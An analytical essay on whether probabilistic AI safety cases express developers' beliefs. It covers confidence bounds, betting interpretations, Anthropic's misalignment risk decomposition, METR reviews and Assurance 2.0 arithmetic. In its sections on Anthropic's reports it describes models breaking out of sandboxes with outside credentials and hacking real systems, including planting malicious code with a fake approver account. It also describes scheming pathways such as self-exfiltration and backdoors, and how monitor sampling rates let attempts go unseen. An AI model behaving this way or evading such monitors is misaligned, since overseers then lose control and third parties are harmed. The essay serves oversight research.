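# Can probabilistic safety cases express what AI developers believe?

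## What is a probabilistic safety case, and what is a developer's belief?

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence behind a claim that some system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to put a system into service, and a regulator or other reviewer then checks the argument for flaws. Companies that build large AI models have been adopting the practice since about 2024. A safety case is probabilistic when its claims come with numbers or graded words such as "low". For example, a developer may put the chance of a serious accident below some figure, or say that it is 95% sure of a step in the reasoning.

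A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system that is either true or false, and the top-level claim is the one that the whole case exists to support. The evidence consists of test results, records and analyses. The argument gives the reasons why this evidence is enough to support the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, adds the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. It also requires the top-level claim to be about an outcome, so "the system is safe enough" qualifies but "we ran the best available tests" does not.

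The running example comes from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). A hypothetical company, RobotCorp, wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The top-level claim is that the agent has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, where unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. A simplified argument for such a claim could be that harm requires the agent to write dangerous code and the company's checks to miss it, that the agent seldom writes such code, and that the checks nearly always catch it. The evidence would be a log of the agent's past work and a trial in which engineers plant dangerous code and count how much the checks miss. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine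 a step of the case if it were true, such as that the planted code may be easier to spot than anything the agent would write.

### From nuclear plants to language models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, firms had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the now usual layout, a tree of claims that rests on evidence, to the 1990s. The method has always had critics, who say it creates false assurance because an adequate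 case is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

AI safety cases included probabilities early on. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes one part of the definition, requiring the estimated probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during a deployment window to fall below a threshold, for example 0.1%. It describes a catastrophe as something like billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A few months later, Buhl and colleagues sketched a case with a threshold of 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The time windows may differ, but the thresholds are four orders of magnitude apart for disasters of roughly similar size. The top-level numbers in this literature have so far been placeholders. Both of these thresholds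 are illustrations, and neither paper derives its figure. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge in their list of open doubts that RobotCorp's target of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation and no assessment of confidence.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard and cited two companies whose policies already included the idea. Anthropic had promised "affirmative cases" for a future tier of more capable models, and Google DeepMind had listed a safety case, checked by a red team, among its deployment safeguards. AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, so it set out to write sketches, with guessed details where experiments were missing.

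Google DeepMind later published an actual safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers praised the case's clarity but had to supply their own definition of "severe harm" because they found none in it. They also could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise. This second problem matters more for the question of belief, because a case that nobody acted on would be poor evidence of what the developer believed.

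Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers borrowed the definition and diagrams of safety cases from other dangerous industries, along with the justification that those industries use them, but left out most of the process. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until decommissioning. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how probable and how severe each one is, then remove or reduce what they can. Some risk always remains, and an identified risk owner must either accept this residual risk or spend more on reducing it. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and assess whether it can be released. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development; the absence of crashes in tests is only one part of the argument that they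 are safe. They also find smaller mistakes, such as a template that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. None of the AI work they list had been through formal peer review.

The complaint fits Clymer and colleagues well, who consider only deployment decisions. It fits Buhl and colleagues less well, since they discuss the whole life of a system, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. For estimating probabilities, the worst omission is probably the hazard analysis. An estimate of the probability of harm adds up the ways harm can come about, and a developer who has not searched for them systematically has little idea what the estimate leaves out. The York paper does not offer a better number, however. The top-level claim in its worked example is absolute (the system does not lead to catastrophic impact),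 and Feakins and colleagues expect many of the older industries' quantitative methods to be hard to apply to AI.

### Three numbers

RobotCorp's "1 in 10,000" is part of its claim. The company's confidence that its argument establishes that claim is a separate number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day and whose forecasts of sun are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the forecaster's record and methods, and it would apply in the same way to a forecast that itself contained a percentage.

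What a decision-maker needs is neither of these but the all-things-considered probability of harm, which allows for the chance that the argument is wrong. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how the three are related in the worst case. Suppose an expert believes, with confidence 1 − x, that a system's probability of failure is below y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic reading puts the failure probability at y if the expert is right and at 1 if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

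(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If RobotCorp has 95% confidence in its claim, then x is 0.05, y is 0.0001, and the bound is about 0.0501, or 1 in 20. That is about 500 times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. The formula also means that supporting a low failure probability requires very high confidence. In the paper's example, an expert who needs to believe that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and who has an argument for 1 in 10,000, must be 99.91% confident in that argument. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim that much confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

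This is a high upper bound, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and a robot with faulty code does not always hurt someone. If RobotCorp could show that its figure was wrong by a factor of 100 at most, the sum would be 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. The company should then still expect harm about six times as often as it states in its top-level claim. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for assumptions of this kind but warn that they are harder to defend.

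The gap also exists without worst-case assumptions. When people are unsure about a small probability, their uncertainty is usually lopsided, because the true value can be far above an estimate near zero but not far below it. In one of the paper's models, an assessor's most likely value for the failure probability is 0.003, but the average over all the values the assessor thinks possible, which is the figure that matters for predicting failures, is 0.01.

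A developer also has some choice about where to put its uncertainty. It can make a bold claim with less confidence or a modest claim with more, as Barrett and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper. RobotCorp might argue for 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or for 1 in 100 at higher confidence, from the same evidence and beliefs. The number in the claim is therefore partly a drafting choice, and a reader can't infer what the company believes from that number alone.

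### Frequency and degree of belief

These numbers rest on two ideas of probability. The first is a frequency, such as the share of heads in a long run of tosses, which is about half for a fair coin whatever anyone thinks. The second is a degree of belief, a measure from 0 to 1 of how likely a particular person thinks something is. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a coin handed over by a stranger. The number of heads in 100 tosses is uncertain even if the coin is fair, and whether the coin is fair is also uncertain.

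RobotCorp's 95% confidence can only be a degree of belief. The 1 in 10,000 looks more like a frequency, but the company will deploy this agent only once, for three months. It therefore can't count failures over many deployments, as a manufacturer can count them over a million tests of a valve. It has to calculate the figure from a model, using estimates of how much dangerous code there will be and what fraction of it will be missed.

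Degrees of belief need some measure too, or they are only talk. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, found one in betting. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Take a contract that pays RobotCorp $10 million in the event of unacceptable harm. At 1 in 10,000 its fair price is $1,000. At 6 in 10,000 it is $6,000, and at 1 in 20 it is half a million. A manager who signs off the first figure and would then gladly pay $5,000 for the contract does not, on this account, believe the figure. (Companies do pay over the odds for insurance because a large loss hurts them disproportionately. The careful version of the account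 therefore reckons the prizes in units of value to the bettor and not in dollars.)

Betting also shows why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone will buy or sell three bets that pay $100 each, at $1 per bet: one on harm from malice, one on harm without malice, and one on harm of either kind. An opponent can sell this person the first two bets for $2 and buy the third for $1. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the opponent keeps $1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Consistent beliefs are enough to avoid a Dutch book, but they can still be wildly wrong.

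The betting test breaks down for catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that during the solar eclipse of August 11, 1999, a man in the UK placed a bet that would have paid £1 million if the world came to an end. He could never have collected. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* give the general objection, which is that the price of a bet measures the chance that the event happens and that somebody pays. For a $10 million accident at a robotics company, that is nearly the same as the chance of the accident. But if a disaster takes the insurers and the banks with it, nobody will be left to pay, so someone who puts its chance at 1 in 10 will pay as little for the bet as someone who puts it at 1 in a billion.

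One fix is to ask people which odds they would regard as fair, without having them bet, but then they can give whatever answer is convenient. Ramsey's broader idea was that belief is what people act on, and that every decision is a kind of bet. Releasing an AI model is a bet in this sense, but it shows only that the expected loss, as the developer counts it, is smaller than the expected gain. If most of the loss would fall on other people, a developer might release a model even while assigning quite a high probability to disaster.

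### When a figure expresses a belief

Ramsey's idea still provides a usable test. A figure expresses its author's belief if the author would act on it after allowing for everything they know, including the ways the argument could be wrong. Otherwise, the figure is only a model-conditional probability, the probability of harm assuming that a given model of the system and its risks is correct. Suppose RobotCorp's analyst calculates 1 in 10,000 but worries that the planted code was too easy to find, and would advise the company to plan and insure as though the risk were 6 in 10,000. The analyst believes the second figure, but can honestly publish the first if readers can tell that it is model-conditional.

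An evidential probability measures how far the evidence supports a claim, rather than a frequency or anyone's belief. Some philosophers defend such probabilities, and a developer might say its figure is one. Rudolf Carnap, who developed one theory of them, required people to base their degrees of belief on their total evidence. A developer's total evidence includes whatever it knows about the weaknesses of its own tests and models, so an evidential probability based on all of it would have to make the same allowance as the all-things-considered probability.

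A probability in an AI developer's safety case may be a number the developer would act on given everything it knows, or it may only follow from a simplified description of the system. A company may also have no single belief to express. Its engineers, safety staff and the executives who decide on a release can hold different degrees of belief, and the published figure may match none of them.

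## How do AI developers state risk in their published arguments?

Since October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published arguments about the danger of its models. Each ends with a verbal risk rating, such as "very low" or "low", in place of a number.

The first of these arguments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run covering the models in use in the summer of 2025. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic as explaining this rating with another unmeasured term, saying that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions.

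Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports regularly under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for developing more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, describes the reports as partly making up for the company's decision to drop its commitment to pause development in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 again rated the risk of sabotage by models up to Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low". In April, Anthropic's update on Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the rating rose to "low".

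The words do not form a steady scale. Anthropic had already stated, in the system card released with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between April and August, that alignment risk "remains" low. Either the company used "low" loosely, to include "very low", or it had changed the rating before announcing the change. The scale is also coarse. In November 2026 Anthropic rated its newer model Claude Mythos 5.2 "low" as well. Help Net Security reported, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, that in a deliberately weakened sandbox the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the same word even though the measured rate had fallen by a factor of twelve. It had a reason for caution, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was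 being tested, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Readers can't tell from a single word how the company weighed these two findings.

### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 contains the most formal argument of the series. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It treats risk as expected harm, meaning the total catastrophic harm that misaligned computations in these models would cause on average, excluding harm that people prevent. A small chance of an enormous disaster can therefore get the same verbal rating as a larger chance of a smaller one.

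The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), sets out the report's definitions. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it meets two conditions. "A reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), and it influences the output or plausibly could. Nobody needs to be able to observe it. Honest mistakes do not count. The other terms sort misalignment into kinds:

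- Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it probably exists, and otherwise *unknown*.
- It is *pervasive* if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should bring it to light. It is *context-dependent* if it needs conditions so narrow that testers could plausibly miss it.
- It is *severe* if it could contribute to one of eight listed pathways to catastrophe. These include sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code for later models to use, and a model copying itself to outside computers.

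The total risk then has three parts: natural misalignment acting through the eight pathways ("covered risk"), natural misalignment acting through some other pathway, and misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. Anthropic splits only the first part further:

covered risk = R(known) + R(unknown pervasive) + R(unknown context-dependent)

Each R is a product of three factors,

R = P × H × U,

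where P is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of the harm that nobody prevents.

Mowshowitz correctly calls these formulas accounting identities. Every case of misalignment is either known or unknown, and every unknown case is either pervasive or context-dependent, so the sum holds whatever the facts are. Any error must be in the values of the factors or in the two parts of the total that have no factors. Anthropic gives those values in a list of claims, each worded as a grade.

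Known misalignment certainly occurs, since staff have seen it. Claim 2 is that its expected harm is low, and Claim 5 is that people are likely to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it. Claim 3 is that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist, and Claim 6 is that its mitigation is "somewhat likely". No claim rates the harm it would do if it existed. Claim 4 is that the probability of context-dependent misalignment multiplied by its harm is low, and Claim 5 also applies to its mitigation.

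Most of these depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning out of sight, keeping things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. If Claim 1 is false, the absence of bad signs elsewhere is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges. The first limitation it lists is that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

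Claim 3 shows how the grades combine. Its four supporting arguments draw, respectively, on experience with earlier models, models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, the training process and the alignment tests. Two of them are taken to show that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely". That step is reasonable if the arguments could fail separately, but much less so if they would fail together, and at least the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment tests both depend on Claim 1.

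### Putting numbers to the words

The report defines its kinds of misalignment with some care, but Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". A reader's conclusions therefore depend on how they interpret those words. Suppose two people accept every claim as worded, count harm in units of one catastrophe, and differ only in how they interpret the risk levels. The numbers below are illustrations and do not come from Anthropic.

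| Kind of misalignment | Factor | Anthropic's grade | Strict reader | Loose reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | P | already observed | 1 | 1 |
| | H | low (Claim 2) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| | U | mitigation likely (Claim 5) | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Unknown pervasive | P | very unlikely (Claim 3) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| | H | none given | 0.1 | 1 |
| | U | mitigation somewhat likely (Claim 6) | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Unknown context-dependent | P × H | low (Claim 4) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
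| | U | mitigation likely (Claim 5) | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| **Covered risk** | sum of the products | | **0.00013** | **0.0525** |

The strict reader arrives at a total of about 1 in 7,700 and the loose reader at about 1 in 19. The second figure is 400 times the first, although the readers differ by no more than 50 times on any single factor and both interpret the words plausibly. The strict reader takes "low" to mean 0.001 and would call a total so far below that "very low". The loose reader takes "low" to mean 0.05, which is about the total they reach. The same claims therefore support the rating before August for the strict reader and the rating after August for the loose reader.

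The two remaining parts of the total raise it further. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. If "low" means the same there as elsewhere, a strict reader has to add 0.001, which is nearly eight times the covered risk, so the most elaborate part of the argument would account for only a small share of the total. Mowshowitz makes the same point without numbers. He argues that a sum can't be smaller than one of its terms, so Claim 8 as written keeps the total at "low" or above. Anthropic could reply that it meant "low" as a ceiling, but the claim isn't worded that way. The other part is harm through pathways that nobody listed. Anthropic addresses it in Claim 7, which is that the threat modelling is sufficient, but Mowshowitz rejects that claim. In his view, a developer that has prepared for eight listed dangers has learned little about how it would handle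 a ninth.

The mitigation factors also vary a good deal, so whether "likely to be mitigated" is a fair description depends heavily on where the model acts. Part of the case for Claim 5 is that a misaligned model would have to try many times, so monitors would see at least one attempt and staff would act on it. One of Anthropic's two automated monitors reads both the prompts and the models' outputs. It samples 25% of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding setups, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At the 25% rate, this monitor has a better than even chance of reading at least one of three attempts, while at 0.2% it takes about 350 attempts to reach even odds. The other monitor adds some coverage, but a monitor can read an attempt without recognising it.

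Claim 6 has a different weakness, because the fraction of harm that people prevent has to be worked out on the assumption that the misalignment exists. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has found it, the tests have failed and Claim 1 is probably false. Mowshowitz concludes that mitigation would be unlikely in that case. Replacing the loose reader's 0.45 with 0.9 would raise their covered risk from 0.0525 to 0.075.

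### Why the rating rose

Anthropic gives two reasons, in different parts of the August report, for raising its risk rating from "very low" to "low". In its summary of the core argument, it concludes from its claims that covered risk is very low, but calls the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty" out of "an abundance of caution". In the overall assessment, it cites recent cybersecurity incidents and adds that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Press accounts reported the second reason, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to the incidents alone.

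In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, with a second fake account to approve the change. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the August rating. It had also disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into outside systems in three earlier tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had put them on the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a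 fourth case, which the first search had missed.

Attacks on strangers' software are not among the eight pathways, and none of the grades in the argument changed enough to alter its result. Anthropic did add caveats to some claims because of the incidents. For example, it was less sure of its argument from deliberately misaligned models after a separate incident at OpenAI that ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The two stated reasons for the higher rating are therefore the same, because the incidents raised the rating by making Anthropic doubt its argument.

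Anthropic is distinguishing, in words instead of numbers, between a model-conditional probability and an all-things-considered one. The risk is "very low" if its claims are right, and "low" after allowing for the chance that they are wrong. Few published safety arguments give both. Anthropic does not say how large that chance is, but a small one would be enough to move the risk from "very low" to "low". If the strict reader thinks the risk would be 0.05 if the argument were wrong, a 2% chance that it is wrong raises the total from 0.00013 to about 0.0011, which this reader counts as "low".

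The phrase "an abundance of caution" makes it unclear what Anthropic believes. People normally use it when they act as if a risk were greater than they think it is. If Anthropic meant that, it believes the risk is "very low" and published a higher rating. If the uncertainty is real, "low" is what the company believes, with no extra caution added, because an all-things-considered judgement has to include that uncertainty. The wording fits both readings, and staff may not have agreed on one. Anthropic had a Claude model review the section and published the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the review's statement that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company".

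Anthropic's conduct does not settle what it believes either. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it described the model as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. Ramsey held that people's beliefs show in what they do. On that view, a change in a risk rating that alters no visible decision reveals little about what the developer believes.

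The August report also retroactively raises an earlier risk rating. In February Anthropic had rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low", and the report changes that to "low". From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology questions were off for contractors who give feedback on the models. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The February rating was wrong because it assumed safeguards that were partly missing. Anthropic had not presented the rating as conditional on the filters working, and its staff presumably did not think of it that way.

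### METR's reviews

Anthropic has let METR review several of these arguments, with publication rights that differ between reviews. The most instructive is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the section of the February report arguing that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to the review, Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model.

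METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample of 16, as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, and so had overlooked the possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can do all of it.

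METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. It agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, it had run its own evaluations of the model and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research.

A conclusion can therefore deserve belief for reasons that the published argument leaves out. METR had low confidence in Anthropic's argument but a high degree of belief in its claim, because other evidence supported it. The formula of Bloomfield and colleagues assumes that an accident is certain if the argument fails, so in such a case it gives only the worst possible risk. Anthropic's own staff may have been in a similar position to METR, since people who work with a model every day learn a good deal about what it can't do, and little of that fits into a questionnaire. If so, the survey was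 a poor record of their reasons.

METR agreed with the rating partly because of an absence of later reports, which nobody could have observed when Anthropic released the model. Its agreement in hindsight therefore doesn't establish that the rating was justified at the time. Anthropic then revised the section, and in its updated review METR no longer objected to how the section presents the evidence, but still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) similarly reviewed two versions of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3.

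By August Anthropic had better evidence on automated research. One test, CoBench, measures how many technical problems a model can trace to their cause, using problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic puts the score at which a model could fully replace its research staff at about 85%. It also changed the threshold in its policy to AI doubling the pace of AI progress, which covers the partial speed-up that METR had found missing in February. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. On the underlying probabilities, it wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A verbal rating is convenient in that situation because people can accept the same word without agreeing on a number.

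METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) followed a much deeper inspection, in which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Comparing only the two risk ratings would therefore miss that METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold, which the policy treats as an early warning.

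In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August section as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the reasoning but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

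### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI mostly states risk as a capability level. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines two levels for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The higher level requires stronger safeguards.

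Such a category describes what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. A "Critical" model with good safeguards could be safer than a "High" model without them. The rule for assigning categories is also deliberately cautious. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer that can't rule out such capabilities might think they are 5% likely or 90% likely.

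Capability categories have one clear advantage over Anthropic's words because outsiders can test them. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI judged that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. No comparable experiment could show that the expected harm from misalignment is "low" rather than "very low".

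Google DeepMind combines capability levels with safety cases. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets critical capability levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before external release, to show that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level. The word "manageable" has no number attached, and it combines a judgement about how large the risk is with one about how much risk is tolerable. For models below the critical levels, the claim can be more absolute. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, DeepMind claimed outright that the model lacked the capabilities in question, without a probability or a qualifier such as "unlikely". An absolute claim is useful because one counterexample refutes it, but readers can't tell from it how surprised DeepMind would be to see one.

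| Developer | Form of the statement | What it grades | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a word such as "low" | expected harm after mitigation | the size of the risk that the word stands for |
| OpenAI | a category such as "Critical" | what the model can do | the probability of harm with safeguards in place |
| Google DeepMind | a capability level, then a safety case | capability, then whether risk is manageable | how sure the company is of the case |

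The ratings would be easier to interpret if they triggered fixed actions, because outsiders could then infer what a company believed from what it did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found few such links between ratings and actions. Companies' commitments were vague enough that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The paper scored twelve companies' safety policies against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would have scored 54%.

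Comparing companies is harder still, because each one grades a different thing and chooses its own words. METR has tried to get round this by running a single pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside the companies start operating outside their developers' control. The judgements in the report are METR's, so they are better evidence of what METR believes than of what the four companies believe.

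## How do doubts about the parts of an argument add up?

Anthropic combined its graded claims into an overall rating by judgement, without a stated rule. Some safety engineers have tried to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves from a degree of belief in each of its parts. One of the most developed methods is Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2020. Barrett and colleagues tried it on part of an AI safety case in their 2025 paper and got discouraging results. The method's inventors have since replaced the rules that produced those results.

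### Soundness before numbers

An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree of argument blocks. Each block connects a claim to the evidence or narrower subclaims that directly support it. It can also include a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the inference to work. Barrett and colleagues expanded a published template for arguing that a model can't do serious harm through cyberattacks. One of their claims is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. The subclaims are that monitoring detects any new type of attack within one day, that staff then revise the safety case within five days, and that the company switches the model off within one day of the safety claim becoming false. These times add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the block includes that condition as a side-claim.

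A defeater can target a claim itself, the evidence for it, or the inference from one to the other. In the example, a successful drill is the evidence that the company would switch the model off, and the defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the same procedure under real pressure. While a defeater is open, the claim it targets and every claim above it count as unsupported. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to help look for defeaters, since people who build a safety case usually want it to succeed. They cite a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch.

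In Assurance 2.0, practitioners attach a number only when the argument is logically sound and no defeater is open. The evidence must also have made a difference. If an engineer thought a claim 94% likely before a test and 95% likely after it, almost none of that confidence came from the test. Practitioners therefore compare the probability of a claim with and without the evidence, but they decide for themselves how big the difference should be.

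Bloomfield and Rushby call a number inside a claim, such as RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000, an internal probability. Confidence in a claim, such as the company's 95%, is an external probability. An indirect probability comes from a standard. For example, a manufacturer shows that it followed the rules for a certain grade of aircraft software, and the standard gives the corresponding figure. Barrett and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers have to work out for themselves how much assurance is enough. Their calculations concern external probabilities.

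### The sum of doubts and the product

Suppose an argument has n components and its conclusion follows if they all hold. Let p₁ be someone's confidence in the first component and d₁ = 1 − p₁ their doubt about it, and so on for the rest. The argument fails if at least one component fails. Adding up the doubts counts a situation twice if two components fail in it, so the total can overstate the probability of failure but never understate it. Therefore

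confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

This rule, the sum of doubts, holds however the components are related. It is exact when no two of the doubts can be true together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that it is exact when the doubts are independent.

The other rule does need independence, which means that learning whether some components hold would not change one's confidence in the others. The probability that they all hold is then

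p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

just as the chance of two heads in two tosses of a fair coin is ½ × ½.

The seven-day claim has seven components: three links from evidence to a subclaim, a side-claim for each link, and the side-claim about timing. Barrett and colleagues first tried made-up confidences, with 60%, 90% and 80% for the three links. Multiplying all seven confidences gave about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the rule that adds them gave no guarantee. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each component by either rule, since 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951 and 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify so much confidence, particularly where it depends on a forecast, such as whether executives would switch off a model that earns money.

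A complete safety case is much bigger than this fragment. With 70 components at 99.3% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 0.993⁷⁰, or about 61%, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives 1 − 70 × 0.007, or 51%. To get back to 95% by the second method, the developer would need about 99.93% confidence in every component.

The 51% is a lower bound, the smallest figure compatible with the 70 separate judgements. It would be right only if no two of the doubts could come true together, which is an odd thing to believe when many of the components depend on the same people, budget and tests. If either all the doubts came true or none did, confidence in the whole argument would be 99.3%. Somebody who is 99.3% sure of each component can therefore consistently be anywhere from 51% to 99.3% sure that the whole argument holds. They may be even more confident in the conclusion itself.

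Treating the bound as a belief can distort a risk estimate. In the RobotCorp example, where the risk was 1 in 100 if the argument failed, 95% confidence gave an overall risk of about 6 in 10,000. With 51% confidence, the overall risk would be about 50 in 10,000, or eight times as high. A regulator who wants a guarantee might prefer the higher figure, but would not learn from it what the company expects to happen.

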